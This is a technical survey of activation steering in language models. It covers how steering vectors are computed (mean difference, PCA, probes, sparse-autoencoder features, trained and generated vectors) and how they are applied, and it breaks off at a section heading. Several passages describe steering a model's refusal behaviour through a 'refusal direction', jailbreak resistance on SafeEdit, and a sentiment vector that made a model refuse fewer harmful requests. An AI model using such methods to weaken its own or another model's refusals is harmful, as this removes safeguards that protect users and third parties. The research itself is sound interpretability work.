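# Activation steering of reasoning and refusal in language models: methods and evaluation

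## What is activation steering?

Activation steering changes what a language model does by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to an intermediate result while the model runs. The prompt and the weights (the parameters learned in training) stay the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Without steering, a model continued the words "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After they added a vector built from the prompts "Love" and "Hate", the model continued the same words with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

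Researchers also call the technique activation engineering or representation engineering, though the second term also covers some methods that train weights. Researchers first used it to control topic, sentiment and truthfulness. Much of the later work concerns how a model reasons through a problem and whether it refuses a request.

### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To make a prediction, the model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation.

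Every layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, both parts act by addition. If h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, then

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

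*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model common in steering research, has the same dimensions.

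The additive design makes steering easy. A steering vector enters the sum in the same form as any layer's output, so later layers process it along with everything else. It also tends to stay there because, as Elhage and colleagues note, information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it.

### The steering rule

The basic rule is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one chosen layer, and v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h. The number α is the steering strength, and h′ is the altered hidden state passed to the next layer. A positive α steers the model towards the behaviour that v represents, a negative α steers it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. Researchers usually compute v with the mean-difference method, which takes the average hidden state of examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the average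 for examples that do not.

Steering also requires choosing which layer and which tokens to modify. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and got the largest effects around layer 13. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

At the layer where it is applied, steering changes the activation h only along the direction v. If v has length 1, the dot product h·v measures how much of h lies along v, and adding αv changes it to h·v + α. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn this narrow change into broad changes in the text, including unwanted ones.

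The rule also adds the same amount to h whether the behaviour is absent or already strong. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation, because α alone does not determine how the steered model will behave.

Papers also measure α on different scales. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between two prompts' activations by α, which they typically keep below 15. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) measures α in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction, while *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) first rescales v to length 1. A strength of 15 in one paper may therefore change the activations less than a strength of 2 in another.

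### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector is a sensible way to control a model only if moving in one direction in hidden-state space changes one recognisable thing. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that many concepts correspond to such directions. It goes back to word vectors, where researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

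In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to disprove, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of linearity should always specify one model, layer, feature and dataset.

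Their examples show why all four matter. The GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, researchers fitted linear probes, classifiers that can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probes distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linearity. Probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%, so the model did have a linear direction, but for a feature the first probes had not tested.

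A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses that information to produce its output, which steering depends on. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) lists idealised criteria for a good steering direction: it should mean the same thing in every context, a longer step along it should produce more of the behaviour, and it should leave other features unchanged. However, directions for different features often overlap, and Braun cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

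The mathematical results in favour of linear directions cover only a model's last layer, whereas steering usually works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem, and they observe that a large share of papers use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it. Those papers' findings still hold for the models they studied, but there is less reason to expect other models or behaviours to respond in the same way.

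### Reasoning models and refusal training

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Ordinary models produce one if the prompt asks them to work step by step. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought as a matter of course, and the base model is the same model before that training. (The term also covers a model before the training that made it a chat assistant.)

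Developers can turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In imitation, often called distillation, developers train the model to reproduce chains of thought that another model wrote. Many developers combine reinforcement learning with some training on written examples. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces this combination to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages, and that training on supervised examples first fixed this.

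Researchers disagree about what the training adds. Some of the studies that Hu and colleagues review find that a base model catches up with its reasoning model when it gets enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that it already had the ability. Others find that reinforcement learning yields solutions the base model never reaches. If a base model can already reason well but seldom does, one well-chosen steering vector might bring out that ability, whereas a vector should not be enough if training builds something new.

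Refusal training has the simpler aim of making the model decline requests for help with harmful acts and answer everything else. For Llama 2 Chat, Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A model can fail by complying with a dangerous request or by declining a harmless one (over-refusal). Refusal is a natural target for steering because researchers have found a direction in the hidden state, called the refusal direction, whose presence correlates with declining.

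### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting, one of two established alternatives to steering, changes the text that the model receives. The user, or the company that runs the model, can write instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation, or supply a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). Unlike prompting, steering requires access to the model's internals, so most steering research uses models with openly available weights.

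Fine-tuning continues the training, so that the weights themselves change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A steering vector for the same model has 4,096 numbers.

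The main advantage of activation steering over prompting is that α sets the strength of the intervention exactly, whereas an instruction to be "slightly more cautious" has no exact size. Turner and colleagues also propose a more speculative advantage, as a hypothesis. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the machinery for eloquent mathematics but assign such text a low probability because it never saw any. Perhaps no prompt would elicit that text, but adding vectors might activate both kinds of machinery at once.

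The advantage of activation steering over fine-tuning is that it doesn't update any weights, so an operator can switch the vector on for one request and off for the next. It also takes less compute, although the saving is modest at small scale. For Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to compute a vector, and ten minutes on two processors to fine-tune on 1,000 examples. The two methods are also more similar than they sound. Li and colleagues point out that adding a constant vector at a layer is the same as changing that layer's bias, a fixed term that many networks already add. They released a version of Llama 2 7B with the steering permanently built into its biases.

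Steering can also test what causes a model's behaviour, which may be its most distinctive use. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) distinguishes several grades of evidence. A direction that only predicts a behaviour is correlated with it. If strengthening or suppressing the direction changes the behaviour, the direction has a causal effect. If the behaviour disappears when the direction is removed, that suggests the direction is necessary, and restoring it afterwards tests whether it is sufficient. A prompt can also change the behaviour, but it does not identify the cause inside the model.

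Studies disagree about whether steering controls models better than prompting or fine-tuning. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and concluded that representation engineering, which includes steering, tends to be more effective than either. Wu and colleagues compared the methods directly on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

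### From word pairs to reasoning models

Earlier methods also altered activations, but they needed extra computation. The Plug and Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier to adjust the hidden states as the model generated text. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues replaced this search with a single subtraction between the activations of two prompts. The first version of their paper, titled *Activation Addition*, used GPT-2 and repeated the results on Llama-13B and GPT-J-6B. In GPT-2-XL, over 90% of completions were about weddings when a wedding vector was added at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it.

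Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention independently in the same year. They shifted the output of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, towards truthful answers. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their main score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so that a model could not score well by answering "no comment" every time. The method raised the score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. On plain LLaMA 7B, with 5% of the questions available to each method, steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Few-shot prompting alone reached 49.5%, and the two together reached 51.4%.

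In October 2023, Zou and colleagues gathered such methods under the name representation engineering and extended them to concepts such as honesty, power-seeking and harmlessness. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which makes the vector less noisy by averaging over hundreds of paired examples instead of relying on a single pair. They tested the method on seven behaviours, including refusal. Other papers often cite this work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), the name on the August 2024 conference version. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed refusal was 0.56 at steering strength −1, 0.78 without steering and 0.86 at +1. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering towards the behaviour slightly reduced it.

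These early vectors mostly concerned what a model says, such as its topic, its tone or its choice between two answers. From 2025, researchers turned to how a model reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues describe several studies that found directions for reflection and for backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Ward and colleagues reported that base models already have latent directions for backtracking before any reasoning training, and Venhoff and colleagues argued that such training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

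## How is a steering direction found?

Researchers find steering directions in three main ways. They compare hidden states from examples with and without a behaviour, pick a direction from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, or train a vector until the model writes the text they want. A newer approach trains a second network to produce the vector from a text description. The choice of hidden states matters as much as the formula used to calculate the direction. A direction that detects a concept almost perfectly can still be poor for steering.

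### Mean difference

Written as a formula for positive examples, which show the behaviour, and negative examples, which don't, the mean-difference method is:

v = mean(positives) − mean(negatives)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two positive examples have the hidden states (2, 1) and (4, 1), which average (3, 1). Two negative examples have (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). The steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Adding it at strength 1 to the average negative state gives (3, 1), the average positive state.

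If the examples come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an idealised case in which every positive state equals its negative partner plus one fixed vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, while other methods may miss it. This result only covers moving negative examples towards positive ones, however. Wehner and colleagues note that the same vector can greatly reduce performance on inputs that already show the behaviour.

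The method needs little data. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the base version of Gemma-2-9B towards safe answers. Using four examples raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 62.3% to 74.6% on SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests with jailbreaks. Results improved up to about 128 examples and then levelled off.

The main weakness is that the average keeps everything that differs between the two sets. If the positive examples are also longer or more formal, v will contain length and formality too. Wording alone can shift the result. *VERS* (2026) reports that one reasoning trace gave nearly the same direction for shortening reasoning as many traces did, but that five paraphrases of one template gave directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

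### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In the simplest version, which Wu and colleagues tested, researchers subtract the mean from the positive examples and take the first principal component. The two positives above, (2, 1) and (4, 1), differ only in their first number, so the first component is (1, 0). This direction captures how the positives differ from each other, which may be unrelated to how they differ from the negatives.

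A better version applies PCA to the differences between positives and negatives. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two variants. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members and runs PCA on the results. The other runs PCA on the differences directly. The variants can give different results because PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean of its inputs, and in the second variant that mean is exactly the vector that the mean-difference method returns.

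In the example, pairing (2, 1) with (1, 1) and (4, 1) with (1, 3) gives the differences (1, 0) and (3, −2). The midpoint variant finds a direction of about (1, −0.62), close to the mean-difference direction of (1, −0.5). The direct variant, which subtracts the mean first, finds (1, −1). A principal component has no natural sign, so EasySteer flips it if the positives lie further in its negative direction.

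Linear artificial tomography (LAT), from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering, uses the differences between randomly paired activations. Wu and colleagues' implementation scales each difference to length 1 and takes the first principal component. LAT doesn't need matched pairs, but many of the random differences have little to do with the concept.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates the probability that a hidden state comes from a positive example:

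p = σ(h·w)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training data are the same labelled hidden states that the mean-difference method uses. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels, and researchers then use w as the steering vector.

The weakness is that w only has to separate the classes. In the example, the first number is 1 for every negative and at least 2 for every positive. A probe with an adjustable threshold, trained for long enough, therefore settles on the direction (1, 0), which ignores the second number even though the classes differ there too.

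A probe also doesn't determine how far to move the hidden state. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the strength at each layer so that the probe's probability reaches about 0.9999. The median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the setting, but some cases needed as much as 249. A hidden state can reach the target probability and still lead to bad text, so the study also had a language model (an "LLM judge") score the outputs.

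### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

a = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and each feature adds its own vector from W_dec to the rebuilt hidden state ĥ. Any of these vectors can be a steering vector.

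Training an SAE requires no labels but a lot of text, so most steering studies use published SAEs, such as GemmaScope for Gemma 2 and LlamaScope for Llama 3.1. The difficulty is choosing among thousands of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that picking the feature most active on texts about the concept often fails because some features mainly respond to a concept in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes.

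The researchers gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's vector promotes most when multiplied by the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, the researchers amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the 20 tokens rose in rank and probability.

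A feature for "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

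Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the model, features with high output scores were mostly in the last third, and few scored high on both. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of concept words in a short text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of that gain follows from the method, because the output score and the word count use the same 20 tokens, but the filtered features also did better when judged by an LLM.

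Steering can also combine features. For each feature, Wang and colleagues calculate how much its average activation and how often it is active differ between positive and negative answers. They keep the features for which both differences exceed a threshold, set the rest to zero and convert the result back into a single vector with W_dec. This amounts to taking a mean difference in the SAE's dictionary and deleting the weaker entries. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that using only the features with the top statistical scores is not the best choice. SAEs often split one concept across several features, and features that point in a similar direction to a probe tend to steer about equally well.

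### Vectors trained by gradient

Instead of calculating a vector from hidden states, researchers can freeze the model and train the vector itself. The simplest version, the supervised steering vector, adds a vector w to each hidden state and adjusts it to make sample responses containing the concept more likely:

loss = −Σ log P(y_t | earlier tokens, prompt; h + w)

Here y_t is the t-th token of the sample response. The method needs only positive responses. Training sets both the length and the direction of w, and Wu and colleagues found the method hard to use when they fixed the length at 1.

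Their own method, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), trains one vector to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For every token it computes a detection score, ReLU(h·w), which is h·w with negative values replaced by zero. During training it averages the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every hidden state:

h′ = h + (average of the top k scores) × w

The training loss combines the language-modelling loss above with a penalty on all scores outside the top k, so that the detector responds to only a few tokens. Once trained, w works like any other steering vector, and the operator chooses its strength α.

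Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train on preferences instead, with a method called reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary response y and a response y_c that contains the concept. They used 72 such examples per concept, with responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. When steering is on, the vector should make y_c more likely than y:

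Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / length of y_c) × log P(y_c | x, steered) − (1 / length of y) × log P(y | x, steered)

The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log P(y | x) − log P(y_c | x), with both probabilities taken from the unsteered model. If the log probabilities are −40 for y and −60 for y_c, β⁺ is 20, so training puts far more weight on y_c, which the unsteered model would rarely write.

The second half of the method teaches the same vector to suppress the concept. It removes the part of the hidden state that lies along w, if that part is positive:

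h′ = h − (ReLU(h·w) / ‖w‖²) × w

Under this change, the ordinary response should be preferred, so a second difference, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of y and y_c. The total loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). Using a random steering strength each time made training more stable.

An earlier preference method, BiPO, compares each response's probability in the steered model with its probability in the unsteered model, which keeps steering from moving the model far from its usual behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues consider this the wrong constraint, because steering often aims at text the unsteered model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

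*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and found that trained vectors usually steer better than calculated ones. However, each concept needs its own training run and sample responses, and the vector can learn incidental features of those responses. Other studies use no sample responses and instead train the vector by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

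### Vectors generated from a description

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce steering vectors. The user describes the goal in words, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the network returns a vector to add to the model's hidden states. The network is a copy of the steered model with its last layers removed and a small module added at the end to convert its final hidden state into a vector. During training, the steered model stays frozen while the network learns to produce vectors that make sample responses more likely.

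Sun and colleagues compared three versions on Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The first takes only the description as input, so it produces the same vector for every prompt. The second also takes the text of the user's prompt. The third takes the description and the steered model's own hidden states on the prompt, and it worked best by a wide margin. The second and third versions produce a vector that changes with the prompt, while other methods use a fixed v.

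The training set had about 16,000 descriptions, and performance on new descriptions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number used. When trained on all of them, the best version steered better towards concepts outside its training set than ReFT-r1 vectors that Wu and colleagues had trained on those same concepts. The network has far more parameters to train than a single vector, so training it is only worthwhile for someone who needs many vectors. The descriptions came from automatic labels of GemmaScope features, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that harder concepts from better sources would make a stronger test.

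### Choices that papers often leave unstated

Two studies can use the same formula and get different vectors because they chose different examples, layers, scales or tokens.

The best contrast pairs differ only in the target concept. A researcher can give the same question two different answers, or put opposite instructions before it. If the answers are labelled A and B, the letters must be assigned at random, or the vector may encode the letter. Wehner and colleagues warn that examples written by a language model can introduce that model's biases. As a control, Yang and colleagues shuffle the positive and negative labels and recalculate the mean difference, which gives a vector whose effects on the model are unrelated to the concept.

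Across 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative hidden states, Braun found that steering was more reliable where the two groups were further apart. This separation predicted reliability whether Braun measured it along the mean difference or along the direction of a trained classifier.

**Layer.** Many researchers steer at a middle layer by habit, while others compute a vector at every layer and keep the one that works best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that the right layer depends on the concept. At some layers, a concept is present in the hidden state but not aligned with the model's output, and adding a mean-difference vector there has no effect. Researchers must also choose between the residual stream and the output of a single attention head or feed-forward block.

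**Normalisation.** Adding a mean-difference vector once moves the average negative state to the average positive one, so its length is meaningful, unlike that of a principal component. The vector (2, −1), for example, is about 2.24 long, so adding it at strength 1 is the same as adding its length-1 version at strength 2.24. *ChainSearch* (2026) scales three kinds of direction for reasoning correctness to length 1 to compare them at equal step sizes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead rescales its principal-component vectors to the length of the mean difference at each layer.

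**Token positions.** Some researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, some read it at the token that contains the answer, and others average it over the whole text. This choice has a large effect.

### Which hidden states give the best vectors?

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that better steering vectors come from hidden states just before the model produces the behaviour. To make a model use emojis, for example, a common method is to average the hidden states of answers full of emojis, but this was one of the worst options.

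The experiments covered three models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and 20 targets in four families: mentioning a thing such as a cat or coffee (11 targets), adopting a tone or style (7), refusing to answer (1) and giving nonsensical answers (1). Each vector v was built from 16 source prompts, then scaled by α and added to the hidden states while the model answered ordinary questions, such as "What supports creativity?" A response counted as a success if the LLM judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rated it as both showing the target behaviour and still readable.

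Only the source text for the hidden states varied: it was an instruction with a question, the same text followed by an answer that showed the behaviour, or the answer alone. The steering rule, the ways of calculating a vector, and the range of layers and strengths stayed the same. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the four families and over four or five ways of calculating the vector.

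| Source text | Hidden states used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Prompt only | Mean of all tokens | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Prompt and answer | Mean of all tokens | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
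| Answer only | Mean of all tokens | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

Ye and colleagues then built prompts that stop right before the behaviour. For the target "dog", one prompt has an instruction to write about dogs, three worked examples and a new question whose answer breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Hidden states from the last token of these prompts gave the best results on all three models, with rates of 38.9% on Llama, 64.0% on Qwen and 62.5% on Gemma. The rates fell to 33.8%, 55.5% and 55.7% without the examples, and to 16.0%, 20.1% and 28.1% without the instruction.

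If the useful signal comes before the behaviour, averaging activations over both a prompt and its answer should work less well than it does. Ye and colleagues propose that the average includes some of this signal because the activations halfway through a cheerful answer also help produce the cheerful text that follows. They tested this explanation in two ways.

The first test used 16 tasks in which the behaviour is complete as soon as it appears, such as giving the opposite of a word. After the model has answered "small" to "big", it has nothing left to prepare. On these tasks, vectors taken from the text before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that included the answer. A program compared the outputs with the correct answers, so the test didn't depend on a judge.

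Second, they took the vectors from prompts with answers and removed their component along the direction found just before the behaviour. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama.

The state before the behaviour still contains a lot of irrelevant information, including the topic of the last question and the chat format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues run the model twice. The full prompt has the instruction, the examples and the unfinished answer, while the tail has only the final question and the unfinished answer. They subtract one last-token state from the other:

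s = h(full prompt) − h(tail)

The steering vector is the average of s over the source prompts. This method, called tail subtraction, is a mean difference in which each negative example is the end of its own positive example, so the local wording cancels out. Using these endings instead of ordinary negative examples raised success from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma, from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama and from 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen. It also helped, though by less, when PCA replaced the average.

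It is less clear why tail subtraction helps. If it works by removing what the full prompt and the tail share, it should help most where they share the most. The hidden states of the full prompt and the tail were most similar on Qwen (cosine similarity 0.82, compared with 0.77 on Gemma and 0.55 on Llama), but Qwen gained the least from tail subtraction of averages.

The main finding also has exceptions. On Gemma, the two strongest ways of calculating a vector did about as well with the average over prompt and answer as with the last token of the prompt. The mean difference scored 78.6% with the average and 76.7% with the last token, while PCA on paired differences scored 82.6% and 82.7%. PCA on paired differences did slightly better than the mean difference here, despite the theoretical case against it. For refusal on Gemma, the mean difference worked best with the last token of the answer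 alone, scoring 62.5% compared with 53.7% for the last token of the prompt, though this was a single target with 80 questions.

The success rates depend heavily on the judge. When Gemma-3-27B scored the same outputs, the success rate of the best source on Llama rose from 38.9% to 86.2%. The average over answers alone was still the worst of the six sources it rescored on every model. Most of the rates are also the best found in a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate how well every method works. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the prompts that stop before the behaviour still beat the answer average by 25 to 41 percentage points. The advice to avoid answer-only averages is therefore well supported for models of this size, but the advantage of these prompts over an average of prompt and answer depends on the model and the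 method.

### Why a direction that detects a concept may not control it

In AxBench tests by Wu, Arora and colleagues, probes and mean-difference vectors detected concepts equally well, but mean-difference vectors were more than twice as good at steering.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain the gap with a formula. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small step along v, the change in that probability is approximately a product:

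change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- **Capacity** is how much the step changes the scores of the next possible tokens relative to each other. It is near zero if later layers ignore the direction.
- **Responsiveness** depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half but only about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand.
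- **Alignment** is the correlation between the tokens that the step promotes and the tokens that express the concept. If it is negative, steering suppresses the concept.

A probe's accuracy does not guarantee properties such as capacity and responsiveness, which Shafran and Geva measured for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models' outputs were sensitive to only a small set of directions, equivalent to about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream, and the set changed with the context. Mean-difference vectors had 26% more capacity than probes. The effect of steering dropped by 84% when capacity was low and by 95% when responsiveness was low. As long as the text stayed fluent, steering mostly favored continuations that were already plausible, with about 94.5% of the probability it added going to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%.

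The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. This may be why HyperSteer did much better when its network received the prompt.

To test the explanation, Shafran and Geva trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma). But the improved probes often only matched the mean difference, which is simpler to compute. The formula also covers only the next few tokens, so it suits the mention of a topic better than a behaviour such as backtracking, which takes several sentences.

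Other experiments found the same gap. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain text. The direction that best separated the two cases reached a success score of 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while another direction reached 0.530. This is compatible with Braun's result, which helps to choose between datasets, not between directions for the same data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of finding a direction for correct answers, including a probe, a mean difference and three trained modules. In small tests, all seven changed the model's output, but none in the intended way.

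Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found vectors that make a model perform a task even though applying the model's output matrix to the hidden state doesn't reveal the answer. This conflicts with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which uses a similar method of decoding to forecast where steering will work. The first study steers tasks and the second steers binary concepts, so a forecast that works for concepts may not carry over to tasks. For now, the only dependable way to find out whether a direction controls a behaviour is to steer with it.

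## How is the direction applied while the model writes?

Once researchers have a direction, they have to choose an operation and a strength. They usually add the same vector to every token, whatever the model is writing. Many methods from 2025 and 2026 instead make the change depend on the hidden state.

### Adding, removing and rotating

In the earlier two-number example, the steering vector was v = (2, −1), the average negative state was (1, 2) and the average positive state was (3, 1). Adding half of v to (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the average positive state.

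Removing a direction deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. Removing v from (3, 1) gives (1, 2), which equals h − v only because (1, 2) is at right angles to v. Removal generally subtracts a different multiple of v from each state. For the positive examples (4, 1) and (2, 1), it subtracts 1.4v and 0.6v respectively, whereas adding v at strength −1 subtracts v from both.

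Removal has no strength to tune, and researchers have used it on refusal and on reflection in reasoning models. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) points out that this drawback rules out partial suppression. Removal can also move a state the wrong way. The negative example (1, 3) has a small negative component along v, so removal moves it to (1.4, 2.8), slightly towards the behaviour. The suppression rule in RePS avoids this by acting only when h·v is positive.

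Rotation turns the hidden state towards v and keeps its length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) u)

The unit vector u points along the component of h perpendicular to v, and γ is the target cosine similarity between the new state and v. With γ = 0.71, the state (1, 2) rotates by 45 degrees to about (2.12, 0.71). Adding v instead gives (3, 1), which points in the same direction as the rotated state but is 41% longer.

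*Angular Steering* uses a fixed plane that contains v and a second axis. It rotates the part of h in that plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest of h unchanged. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on this method and writes the rotation as an ordinary two-dimensional rotation matrix. In terms of rotation, removal always leaves h at 90 degrees to v, and addition can never turn h by a full 180 degrees.

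The case for rotation is that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale each hidden state to a standard size before every attention and feed-forward block, so the blocks mostly respond to its direction. *Spherical Steering* (2026) rotates the state along the shortest path towards v and keeps its length fixed, because changing the length might degrade open-ended text.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this reasoning in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity were nearly as accurate when trained only on the direction of the hidden state as when trained on the full state. Probes trained only on the hidden state's length did little better than chance.

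They then compared rotation with addition, choosing α separately for each token so that both methods produced the same direction. At a strong setting (γ = 0.7), rotation raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) and lowered accuracy on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) much more than addition did. Making the rotated state 1.2 times longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. So length carries little information about the concept but affects how fluently the model writes. The best length is unknown, because 1.2 was the largest factor they tried, and they steered only one layer of each model.

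### Why a constant vector is a bias term

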